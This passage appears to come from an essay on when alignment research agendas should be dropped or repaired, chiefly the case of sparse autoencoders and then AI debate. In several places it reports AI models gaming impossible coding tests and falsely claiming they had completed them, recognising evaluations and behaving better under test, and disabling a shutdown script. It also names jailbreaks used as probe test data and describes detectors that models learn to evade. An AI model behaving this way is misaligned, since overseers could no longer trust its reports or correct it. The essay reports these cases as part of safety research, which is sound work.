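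If the tell group suffered the full penalty, the alternative's 8% would shrink to about 2.4%, and the group should stay with its current agenda. Any lasting penalty of more than about a third would reverse the decision, so it matters a good deal whether the figures apply.

Some scientists change direction because their work is already going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues tried to account for this by studying events that researchers did not choose, such as the pandemic or the retraction of a study they had built on, and still found a penalty for moving. Even then, the researchers decided for themselves how far to move. Those who stay put are also mostly people who still have something to do in their field. The tell group needs to know how it would do compared with people who stayed on an agenda that had stopped working, and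 the headline figures do not isolate those people.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of the study, praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result. It also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and criticized the study for paying too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. A further problem for alignment is that citations are a poor measure of whether research has made AI safer.

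Many moves within alignment are also small. If the tell group gave up its detectors for interrogation, it would still cite much of the same literature, so by Hill and colleagues' measure it would hardly have pivoted. The large penalty is more relevant to an interpretability researcher considering a move into arms control.

### What has already been spent

Suppose the tell group has spent five years and $3 million, and one of its members argues that stopping now would waste them. This is the sunk-cost error. The time and money are gone whether the group continues or stops, so they are not a reason to do either. To check for this error, the group can ask whether it would continue the project if it had inherited it yesterday for free, with its software, data and poor record. If not, it should stop.

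The opposite error is to treat the group's members as beginners. Duerr and Fischer point out that existing equipment and expertise reduce the resources needed for further work. If the group can run an experiment in a week that would take newcomers three months, that is a reason to stay, because the time saved is on work still to be done. But such advantages favour staying only to the extent that they would be less useful on another agenda. The group's collection of recorded lies would also help it test an interrogation method, and people who have spent years being misled by their own detector's results have probably learned to spot a bad experiment.

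Work on a doomed idea can produce such skills too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Morley kept looking, and Fleisher notes that this later work also found no ether but greatly improved experimental design, which proved useful for other purposes. Such by-products don't make a stalled agenda worth continuing, since a productive agenda has by-products too.

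It can be hard to tell from outside whether a researcher who stays with a stalled agenda is brave or stubborn. In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, Fleisher argues that people who pursue improbable theories are courageous rather than reckless when they are responding to real reasons to think their work will help the inquiry succeed. An important test that nobody else is running would be such a reason, but five years already spent on the agenda would not.

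### Deadlines

If very capable AI is coming soon, the group should compare the chances of success before that AI arrives, rather than comparing one year with the next as it has so far. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), most fears a situation in which AI systems speed up AI development while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans. A result that came too late for that situation would be of little use.

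A deadline counts most heavily against agendas that need years of preparation before they can succeed. For example, a deep agenda might have no chance of success for four years, while its researchers work out the theory, and then a 25% chance every year. A quick agenda might instead have an 8% chance every year from the start.

| Years until the deadline | Deep agenda | Quick agenda |
|---|---|---|
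| 3 | 0% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 34% |
| 6 | 44% | 39% |
| 10 | 82% | 57% |

The better choice switches from the quick agenda to the deep one when the expected deadline moves from five years to six, but hardly anyone can predict the arrival of very capable AI to within a year. If a researcher thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, the deep agenda has a 41% chance of succeeding in time and the quick one has a 39% chance. She would wrongly choose the quick agenda if she planned only for the three-year case because it frightened her more. A substantial chance of a very short deadline therefore does not automatically rule out slow work.

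Critics of deadline reasoning worry that it steers people away from deep work altogether, a concern one of them raised in the dispute over DeepMind's change of direction. General relativity is an example of work a field could lose this way. Duerr and Fischer recall that the theory produced a burst of results until the late 1920s, then stagnated and drifted out of the mainstream of physics until the mid-1950s, when it revived spectacularly. They cite it against Laudan's advice to follow the fastest progress, since a theory may be progressing slowly only because few people are working on it. But a physicist in 1930 with ten years to save the world would still have been right to work on something else, because the revival was more than two decades away.

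The critics' stronger point is that a field that always expects very capable AI in five years will always choose five-year projects. If the AI takes twenty years to arrive, the field will never have started a ten-year project, even though it had time to finish two. This is a good reason to keep some longer projects going.

### When AI does the research

AI systems can already do some alignment research, and they may soon do a great deal more. Suppose they let the tell group fit five years of work into one. After its two barren years, the group is 13.4% confident that its agenda is sound, so the chance of success in the coming year rises from 5.3% to

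13.4% × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 12%.

If AI speeds up the stalled agenda and the alternative equally, their ranking stays the same. The alternative's chance rises from 8% to 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, so comparing the stalled agenda's new chance with the old 8% would wrongly favor staying.

The stalled agenda gains less from AI because extra labour can't make a false core claim true. However much work the AI does, the agenda's chance of success within the year can't rise above 13.4%. The alternative would reach 15.4% if AI doubled its speed. The group should stay only if AI speeds up the stalled agenda a lot and the alternative just a little. For example, if AI made work on the stalled agenda five times as fast, staying would make sense only if it made work on the alternative less than about 1.6 times as fast.

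Carlsmith thinks that how much AI speeds up an agenda will depend largely on how easily people can tell good work from bad, because it is hard to train an AI system to do something, or to trust it afterwards, if nobody can judge the results. Work is easiest to judge when it improves a number, such as how often a model cheats. Next comes ordinary experimental science, in which people have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with more experiments. Formal methods help too, since mathematicians are good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check a fully formal one. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as clarifying what an agent is or criticising a plan that nobody can test yet, because people can only judge it by thinking and arguing.

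On this view, the tell agenda should speed up a good deal, because most of its work is experimental. Wentworth's work on natural abstraction should speed up only in part. An AI system might quickly prove a theorem he has stated precisely, but a proof checker can't determine whether he has found the concept he needs.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less optimistic about experimental work. They agree that proofs and code are "crisp" tasks, which people can check. But they argue that even routine-looking alignment experiments involve many judgements that people make badly, such as whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour outside it. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans are least likely to notice. Carlsmith would reply that other sciences face similar problems and still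 make progress. Bowkis and colleagues answer that scientists in other fields can usually discover their mistakes later without serious harm, whereas wrongly judging an AI system safe could lead a company to release a dangerous one.

Their evidence from 2026 is a particular problem for stalled agendas. They report that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29% of samples. If lying leaves no trace in a model, building the tell group's detector is also an impossible task. Suppose the group's AI researchers falsely reported success in 29% of their failures. The chance of a true success is 12%, so only about a third of reported successes would be real. Before the group treated new results as a reason to stay, it would need to test the detector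 on lies the AI researchers had never seen.

Conceptual agendas may also be worth pausing until AI can help with them. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking everything else, including conceptual work. A group that had run out of ideas could write down its progress and resume once AI systems were doing trustworthy conceptual work. But the systems may never become trustworthy enough, or may do so too late. Carlsmith warns that there might not be enough time to use such help even if it arrives, and he thinks that some conceptual work will be needed on the way to safe superintelligence.

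AI may be least helpful in deciding whether to abandon an agenda. Bowkis and colleagues list judging which research directions are worth pursuing as one of the important tasks that people supervise badly. They also warn that automated researchers built from the same model may make the same errors. If twenty copies of one model all advised the tell group to stop, the group would have far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

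## What negative results show: the case of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method it had spent much of 2024 trying to improve. Unlike the tell group's results, which are invented, this team's results are real, and it published them along with its reasons for the decision. Researchers still disagree about how much those results proved.

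### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model computes long lists of numbers for every word it reads, and the part of the network that computes one of these numbers is called a neuron. By the early 2020s most interpretability researchers thought that few neurons stood for a single concept, which would make models harder to interpret. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

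The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, and these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the overlap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Let x be the list of numbers the model has computed at some point in a text.

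1. The SAE turns x into a much longer list z, often 32 times as long, using the formula z = f(Wx + b). Training sets the values of W and b, and f replaces negative or small results with zero. Each entry in z is one unit of the SAE.
2. Each unit j has its own direction, dⱼ. The SAE multiplies every direction by its unit's value and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of x: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … (plus a constant).
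3. Training adjusts the SAE to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) as small as possible. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many units. The number λ sets the balance between them.
4. Researchers collect the texts that activate each unit most strongly, and a language model writes a label for the unit, such as "legal terminology".

Suppose x has two numbers and the SAE has three units, with the directions (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for food and (0.6, 0.8) for sarcasm. If x is (0.6, 0.8), the SAE could copy it perfectly with 0.6 of France and 0.8 of food, or with 1 of sarcasm. The first option adds 1.4 to the penalty and the second adds 1, so training favours sarcasm. That is correct if the text is sarcastic, but the SAE would also use the sarcasm unit if the same x came from a text about French food.

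In 2023 researchers applied SAEs to small models and found features that activate on DNA sequences and legal language. By 2024 they had applied SAEs to leading models. Anthropic increased the activation of one feature in Claude until the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer.

The strongest supporters of sparse autoencoders hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts, with each unit standing for exactly one. Somebody could then check that nothing dangerous was on the list, a plan known as enumerative safety. With such a list, the tell group could have looked up the unit for lying and stopped training detectors.

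SAEs were a method within a larger agenda called ambitious interpretability. The agenda's core claim is that people can break a network down completely, or nearly so, into parts they understand. Using SAEs required two auxiliary assumptions, that neurons are too tangled to read directly and that an SAE's units match the concepts the model uses.

### The harmful-intent test

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE with, so most researchers measured how accurately an SAE reproduced the model's activity with a given number of active units. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team recalled working this way for months without learning much about whether SAEs could do what the team hoped, because nobody knew how accurate the reproduction had to be.

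In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve the ambitious goals, they should already be useful for something, and that a fair test would compare them with the best simple method for the same job.

The team tested the methods on detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results, much like the tell group's detector. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE units.

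They expected the ordinary probe to do best on familiar kinds of request, since it could use any information that helped. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds, because an ordinary probe might have learned accidental quirks of its training examples, while a handful of units for concepts like danger or violence should stay relevant.

The team used jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training examples, and two others appeared only in the final test, so that some requests would be unfamiliar. The team also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples, which came from other datasets and used the unseen jailbreaks.

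The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single-unit probes sometimes came close to the ordinary probe but never matched it. Probes with five or more units nearly matched it. They did almost perfectly on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

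The team had also tried to repair the SAEs, which had not been trained on the model's own side of conversations, by training them further on chats. Their scores rose, but not enough. Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. An ordinary probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests when it used an SAE's copy of the model's activity instead of the original, and still 0.039 lower after the extra training.

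The SAEs did help prepare the test. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this difference between the datasets and others like it. This also helped the ordinary probe, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

### More tasks and random baselines

Harmful intent might just have been a poor task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. They made the tasks harder in four ways that ought to favour readable units: few training examples, a lopsided mix of answers, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones.

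Someone who tries many SAEs on every task and reports the best will find some wins by luck, like the tell group with its forty adjustments. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on a trial set, then uses it on fresh data. They compared her results with and without SAE probes among her options. With plenty of data, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would get slightly worse. SAE probes didn't meaningfully help her when examples were few or when one answer was much more common than the other. For the other two difficulties, they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. The SAE probe did no better on average with wrong labels, and it often did worse on unfamiliar examples.

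They also checked the use that had gone well at DeepMind, which was finding quirks in a dataset. Simpler methods, such as reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest, could find similar quirks.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They first built artificial activity out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with one unit per direction on it. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE that misses rare directions cannot provide a complete list of a model's concepts, and a concept such as deceiving one's developers may be rare.

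The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest units and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43% of the directions. When all the directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs found 3 out of 3,200. A small design change made a large difference, so there is some hope of repairing SAEs.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so the researchers compared normal SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. Some restricted SAEs kept their directions fixed at random values, while others could move them only part of the way from a random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well language models' labels for their units held up, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a single fact without disturbing others.

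The best of these was not entirely random, because its directions could move, but only if they kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to a concept it began at right angles to, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does teach an SAE something, but the usual scores barely reflect how much. The good scores of 2023 and 2024 were therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than they had seemed. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

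### From the results to the decision

DeepMind's reasons for deprioritising SAEs, which predate the random-baseline tests, come to roughly this:

1. If SAE units matched the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should detect harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks about as well as an ordinary probe, or better.
2. These probes did worse.
3. Other groups had got poor results when they used SAEs for other probing tasks, for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour.
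4. SAEs had faults of their own, such as units that stay silent on clear examples of their concept.
5. Where SAEs had beaten simple methods in a proper comparison, the task was usually narrow or contrived. If they were a great advance, good uses for them should have been easier to find.
6. The team should therefore work on other things for now.

Smith and colleagues' conclusion is about whether to pursue SAE research. They did not say that SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them. They found it very hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one, and noted that a recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, seemed to have partly fixed one fault. They could imagine returning to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on the main problems. That is a pause by the definitions used here, though a rather loose one, because they did not say what progress would count as significant.

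### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, rejected the first step. He argued that even a perfect SAE, whose units captured every concept in the model, might not give better probes. In his view, the experiment instead tested the idea that detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was.

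Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out 50% confident that SAEs find a model's real concepts, and thinks SAE probes would lose this contest 90% of the time if SAEs don't find them. If she expects the probes to lose only 10% of the time when SAEs do find them, a loss should cut her confidence to 10%, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. If she agrees with Marks and expects the probes to lose half the time in that case, a loss should cut her confidence only to about 36%.

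The DeepMind team largely conceded this point. It wrote in its post that it had become much more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar examples. But a member of the team replied that the decision had never been based on one experiment, and that people cared about detecting harmful intent, so an SAE that did it badly was a worse tool whatever the reason.

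Both sides are right about different claims. The probing results are weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, and somewhat stronger evidence about whether anyone should use them to build detectors. The evidence from the other failures accumulates, but less than it would if the failures were independent. Three independent results as weak as the one in the example would lower 50% confidence to about 15%. If all three tests share the fault Marks described, together they provide little more evidence than one test would.

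Marks also thought the team had drawn too narrow a conclusion. When a simple method that does not look inside the model matches an SAE, the task may never have needed interpretability, and the result should slightly lower one's opinion of the whole field, not just of SAEs. This happened in one of his own projects, an "auditing game" in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. SAEs helped the second group, but so did an ordinary search through the model's training data.

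Marks thought a fairer test was one where somebody uses the labels on the units. He and his colleagues had worked with a program that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had wrongly learned to rely on gender. They found the units for gender and switched them off, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made him less confident the method would work on harder cases, but he didn't think it undermined the reason for expecting it to. He also granted that people who had been counting on a complete and accurate list should change their views substantially, though he had never been counting on one himself.

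### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

Detecting harmful intent was a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a proxy task by asking whether you would really believe you were closer to the goal if you succeeded at the task.

That check covers what success would mean, but a group deciding whether to quit also needs to know what failure would mean. In the example above, a win for the SAE probes would have raised the confidence in SAEs of someone who agreed with Marks from 50% to about 83%, since poor SAEs would seldom win. The actual loss lowered it only to 36%. The harmful-intent test was therefore better for justifying more work than for justifying a stop. To justify stopping, a group needs a test that the idea would very probably pass if it were right.

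The main danger of proxy tasks is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it directly (Goodhart's law). The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss all the lies that matter. SAE research had already had a similar problem. Researchers spent a long time making SAEs copy their input more accurately, but tests on the artificial data later showed that an SAE can copy well while missing most of the concepts.

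A proxy can also fail because the model changes. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour was 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity that went with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They used a simple steering method, and SAEs did no better.

### Two weeks at a time

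In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced a wider turn away from complete reverse-engineering and used this episode as its opening example. Its new rule was to start with a problem that matters for safety, pick a proxy task, and try the simplest methods first.

In one project, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine the model's internals to find this out.

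The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but with time limits. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction looks promising, and drops the direction if nothing has come of it. Researchers should set the limit in advance, preferably review the work with someone outside the project, and extend the limit no more than once if they still have no proxy task.

Like the tell group's agreement to wait one year for a result, the two-week limit makes it harder to keep making excuses. But it applies to a single line of experiments. The team says that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer, and no one could judge ambitious interpretability as a whole in two weeks. A group that dropped every line without early results would in effect abandon, without deciding to, any agenda whose first results take a year.

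### The case for the ambitious aim

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of complete understanding. He compared current methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, which yields a few clues at a time and can mislead. He likened understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which quickly reveals assumptions the programmer did not know she was making. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may differ greatly from today's.

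Gao argued that progress toward the ambitious aim can be measured. One way is to replace part of a model's activity with what a written explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so for now researchers use weaker measures and try to work up to the stricter ones.

His evidence of progress came from circuits, sets of model parts that together produce a behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team could now explain behaviours of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. He hoped the approach might eventually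 produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's tiny first language model.

One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Examining one part at a time does not help, the commenter argued, since an unexamined part might overturn the answer. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. Gao had conceded that complete understanding might be impossible, but argued that the benefit would be large enough to justify pursuing it.

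Another commenter gave a better reason for continuing the agenda. If a company uses a detector's warnings to correct its models, it also rewards models for hiding what the detector looks for. A deeper understanding of the models might be harder to evade. This would matter to the tell group, whose detector could stop working because people relied on it.

Richard Ngo, the researcher who invoked Newton and Darwin against the DeepMind team, wrote in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his complaint was less about this team than about a generation of safety researchers who no longer hoped to understand intelligence. He thought the team's work was more principled than much else in the field. He also thought the older researchers who had lost that hope at least knew what they had given up, but worried that newcomers would not know.

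Ngo also cited the history of AI as a precedent. He said the field spent its first decades trying to understand thinking, then put that attempt on hold with deep learning to improve scores that were easier to read. Deep learning made far more progress than earlier approaches, so the precedent also shows how much a field can achieve by pursuing measurable results. But deep learning produced capable systems that nobody understands, which is a poor outcome for safety. Whether interpretability would go the same way depends on whether its proxy tasks reward understanding, as the auditing game does.

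The DeepMind team agreed that its approach might sacrifice breakthroughs and that some of the field should work on basic science, but it thought too many people already did because they enjoy it. It said that perseverance is easy compared with "figuring out which ideas are the great ones". Newton's example doesn't show how to do that, because we remember him for having picked a good idea.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

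Anthropic's team had a more immediate reason for its own turn in December 2026. Models were becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which needs written reasoning much less than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team was also spending more time investigating actual misbehaviour, which often involves working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

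Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into plain text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

These reasons are about what Anthropic needs soon. They would hold even if someone were certain to understand neural networks completely by 2040, so they are not evidence that the ambitious aim is impossible. The difficulty of giving a complete account is some evidence of that, but that evidence came from years of work that mostly assumed neurons were the wrong place to look.

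### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this assumption was a mistake. He had helped to discover the evidence for superposition in 2019, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He looked again at the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it responds to a V shape that both share. He also retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, and the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

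He reports similar results for language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts the two separately. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He says a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of inputs has often expanded beyond its original function. For example, one that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

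Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activity and on what one counts as a single job. These choices could inflate the figure, since a determined reader can find a common theme in almost anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on such judgements in their follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the main processing layers of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text.

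That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels on Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped SAEs reached 88% in a similar test. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper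 and the other about the Gospel of John. In both cases, it was adding the word "John".

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though mostly ones for related concepts.

These findings are compatible with superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is a claim about how many concepts a network packs into a space, and that a neuron can have several meanings without it. Superposition can also occur when each neuron has a single meaning. SAEs usually read the channel that carries information between layers, which has only 2,304 numbers in one model that Korznikov and colleagues studied. Many more neurons than that write to the channel,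 so their contributions have to overlap there. The neuron findings make an SAE less necessary as a first step, but there may still be superposition for it to untangle.

Evidence that neurons are readable revives the ambitious aim in one respect. The failures of SAEs counted against that aim because SAEs seemed to be the only way to get readable parts. If neurons are already readable, those failures show only that researchers chose a bad tool, and the agenda can continue without assuming that it needs SAEs. This is a repair, and it makes new predictions, such as how a model will behave when researchers replace a neuron with its description.

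But even with readable parts, researchers still have to explain how the parts work together and show that nothing important is missing. In a network with a million neurons, 3% unexplained is 30,000 neurons, which leaves plenty of room for something dangerous. Researchers have also mostly checked descriptions of neurons on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, notes that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate bad behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in situations that produce such behaviour.

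Other researchers are even less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Anthropic did not return to the ambitious aim either. Its change of priorities came ten days after the neuron study, though that change had been under way for a year.

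Even so, the neuron findings are a reason to be cautious about negative results in general. Researchers gave up on neurons after tests that looked decisive. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic graded the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and that a project he had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He now blames weak tools and old designs. If he is even partly right, the tests were accurate for the neurons and methods of 2023, but researchers were wrong to treat the results as permanent. The results against SAEs could become outdated in the same way.

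### What became of each part

No single word covers what happened to SAEs, because different groups did different things with different parts.

| Part | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The aim of complete understanding | DeepMind's team abandoned it, Anthropic's no longer puts it first, and Gao and Cammarata have defended it |
| The assumption that neurons are too tangled to read | Cammarata dropped it, which repairs the ambitious agenda |
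| The hope that SAEs would give a complete, crisp list | DeepMind's team gave it up for SAEs in their current form |
| Work on improving SAEs | DeepMind's team paused it, and others continue with repairs |
| SAEs as a way to find surprises | Salvaged for exploring models and cleaning datasets |
| Copying activity through a readable middle step | Salvaged, with sentences in place of units |

Researchers are still repairing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), for example, describes an SAE that works on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The DeepMind team also credits SAEs with helping to show that models represent whether they have information about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead. In both cases researchers had no labelled examples to train a probe on, because they didn't know in advance what to look for.

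The most successful salvage is in the last row of the table. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the SAE's two-part design but replaces its units with ordinary language. One copy of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's output did not mention its belief that it was being tested. Subhash Kantamneni co-led both this work and the earlier study of 113 tasks on which SAEs did poorly.

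The new method inherits a weakness from the design of SAEs. Its training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the model's activations, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. SAEs have shown that an accurate reconstruction can come from the wrong concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Claude with independent methods, and anyone who relies on the descriptions will have to do the same.

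DeepMind paused its SAE work without setting a definite condition for returning to it, and the random-baseline tests could also help supply one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a new SAE design would deserve more trust if it clearly beat its random baselines. DeepMind's team could also require the design to recover rare concepts as well as common ones in artificial data, and agree to revisit SAEs when a design meets both conditions.

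## Telling a repairable fault from a fatal one: debate and agent foundations

When Smith and colleagues paused their work on sparse autoencoders, they did not know whether the method's faults were fundamental or fixable. Failed tests alone could not show which, because each test relied on auxiliary assumptions as well as the core claim (the Duhem problem). A group in this position needs other evidence to determine which of the two is at fault.

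The debate and agent foundations agendas both met serious obstacles. Researchers working on debate found a serious fault in 2020 and published a partial repair in 2025. In 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, which studied idealised agents mathematically, but did not point to any particular fault in the theory.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge on their own. One AI system gives an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge who knows less than either decides who won. Training then rewards the winner. The core claim is that an honest debater will beat an equally capable dishonest one, because every false answer has a weak point that the opponent can show to the judge.

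*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that makes a large change to a computer program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second AI replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

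The debaters examine only one path through the argument because the whole argument may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short even when a version people could judge would be far too long to write out.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that if debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could get correct answers to every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe many of them are far too hard for the judge to check alone. But perfect play may need unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

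### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments on debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
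|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Debaters state explicit claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
| Using a vague word and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which does not know where the debate went next |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Stating a probability slightly too high | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are, as well as on which answer is better |

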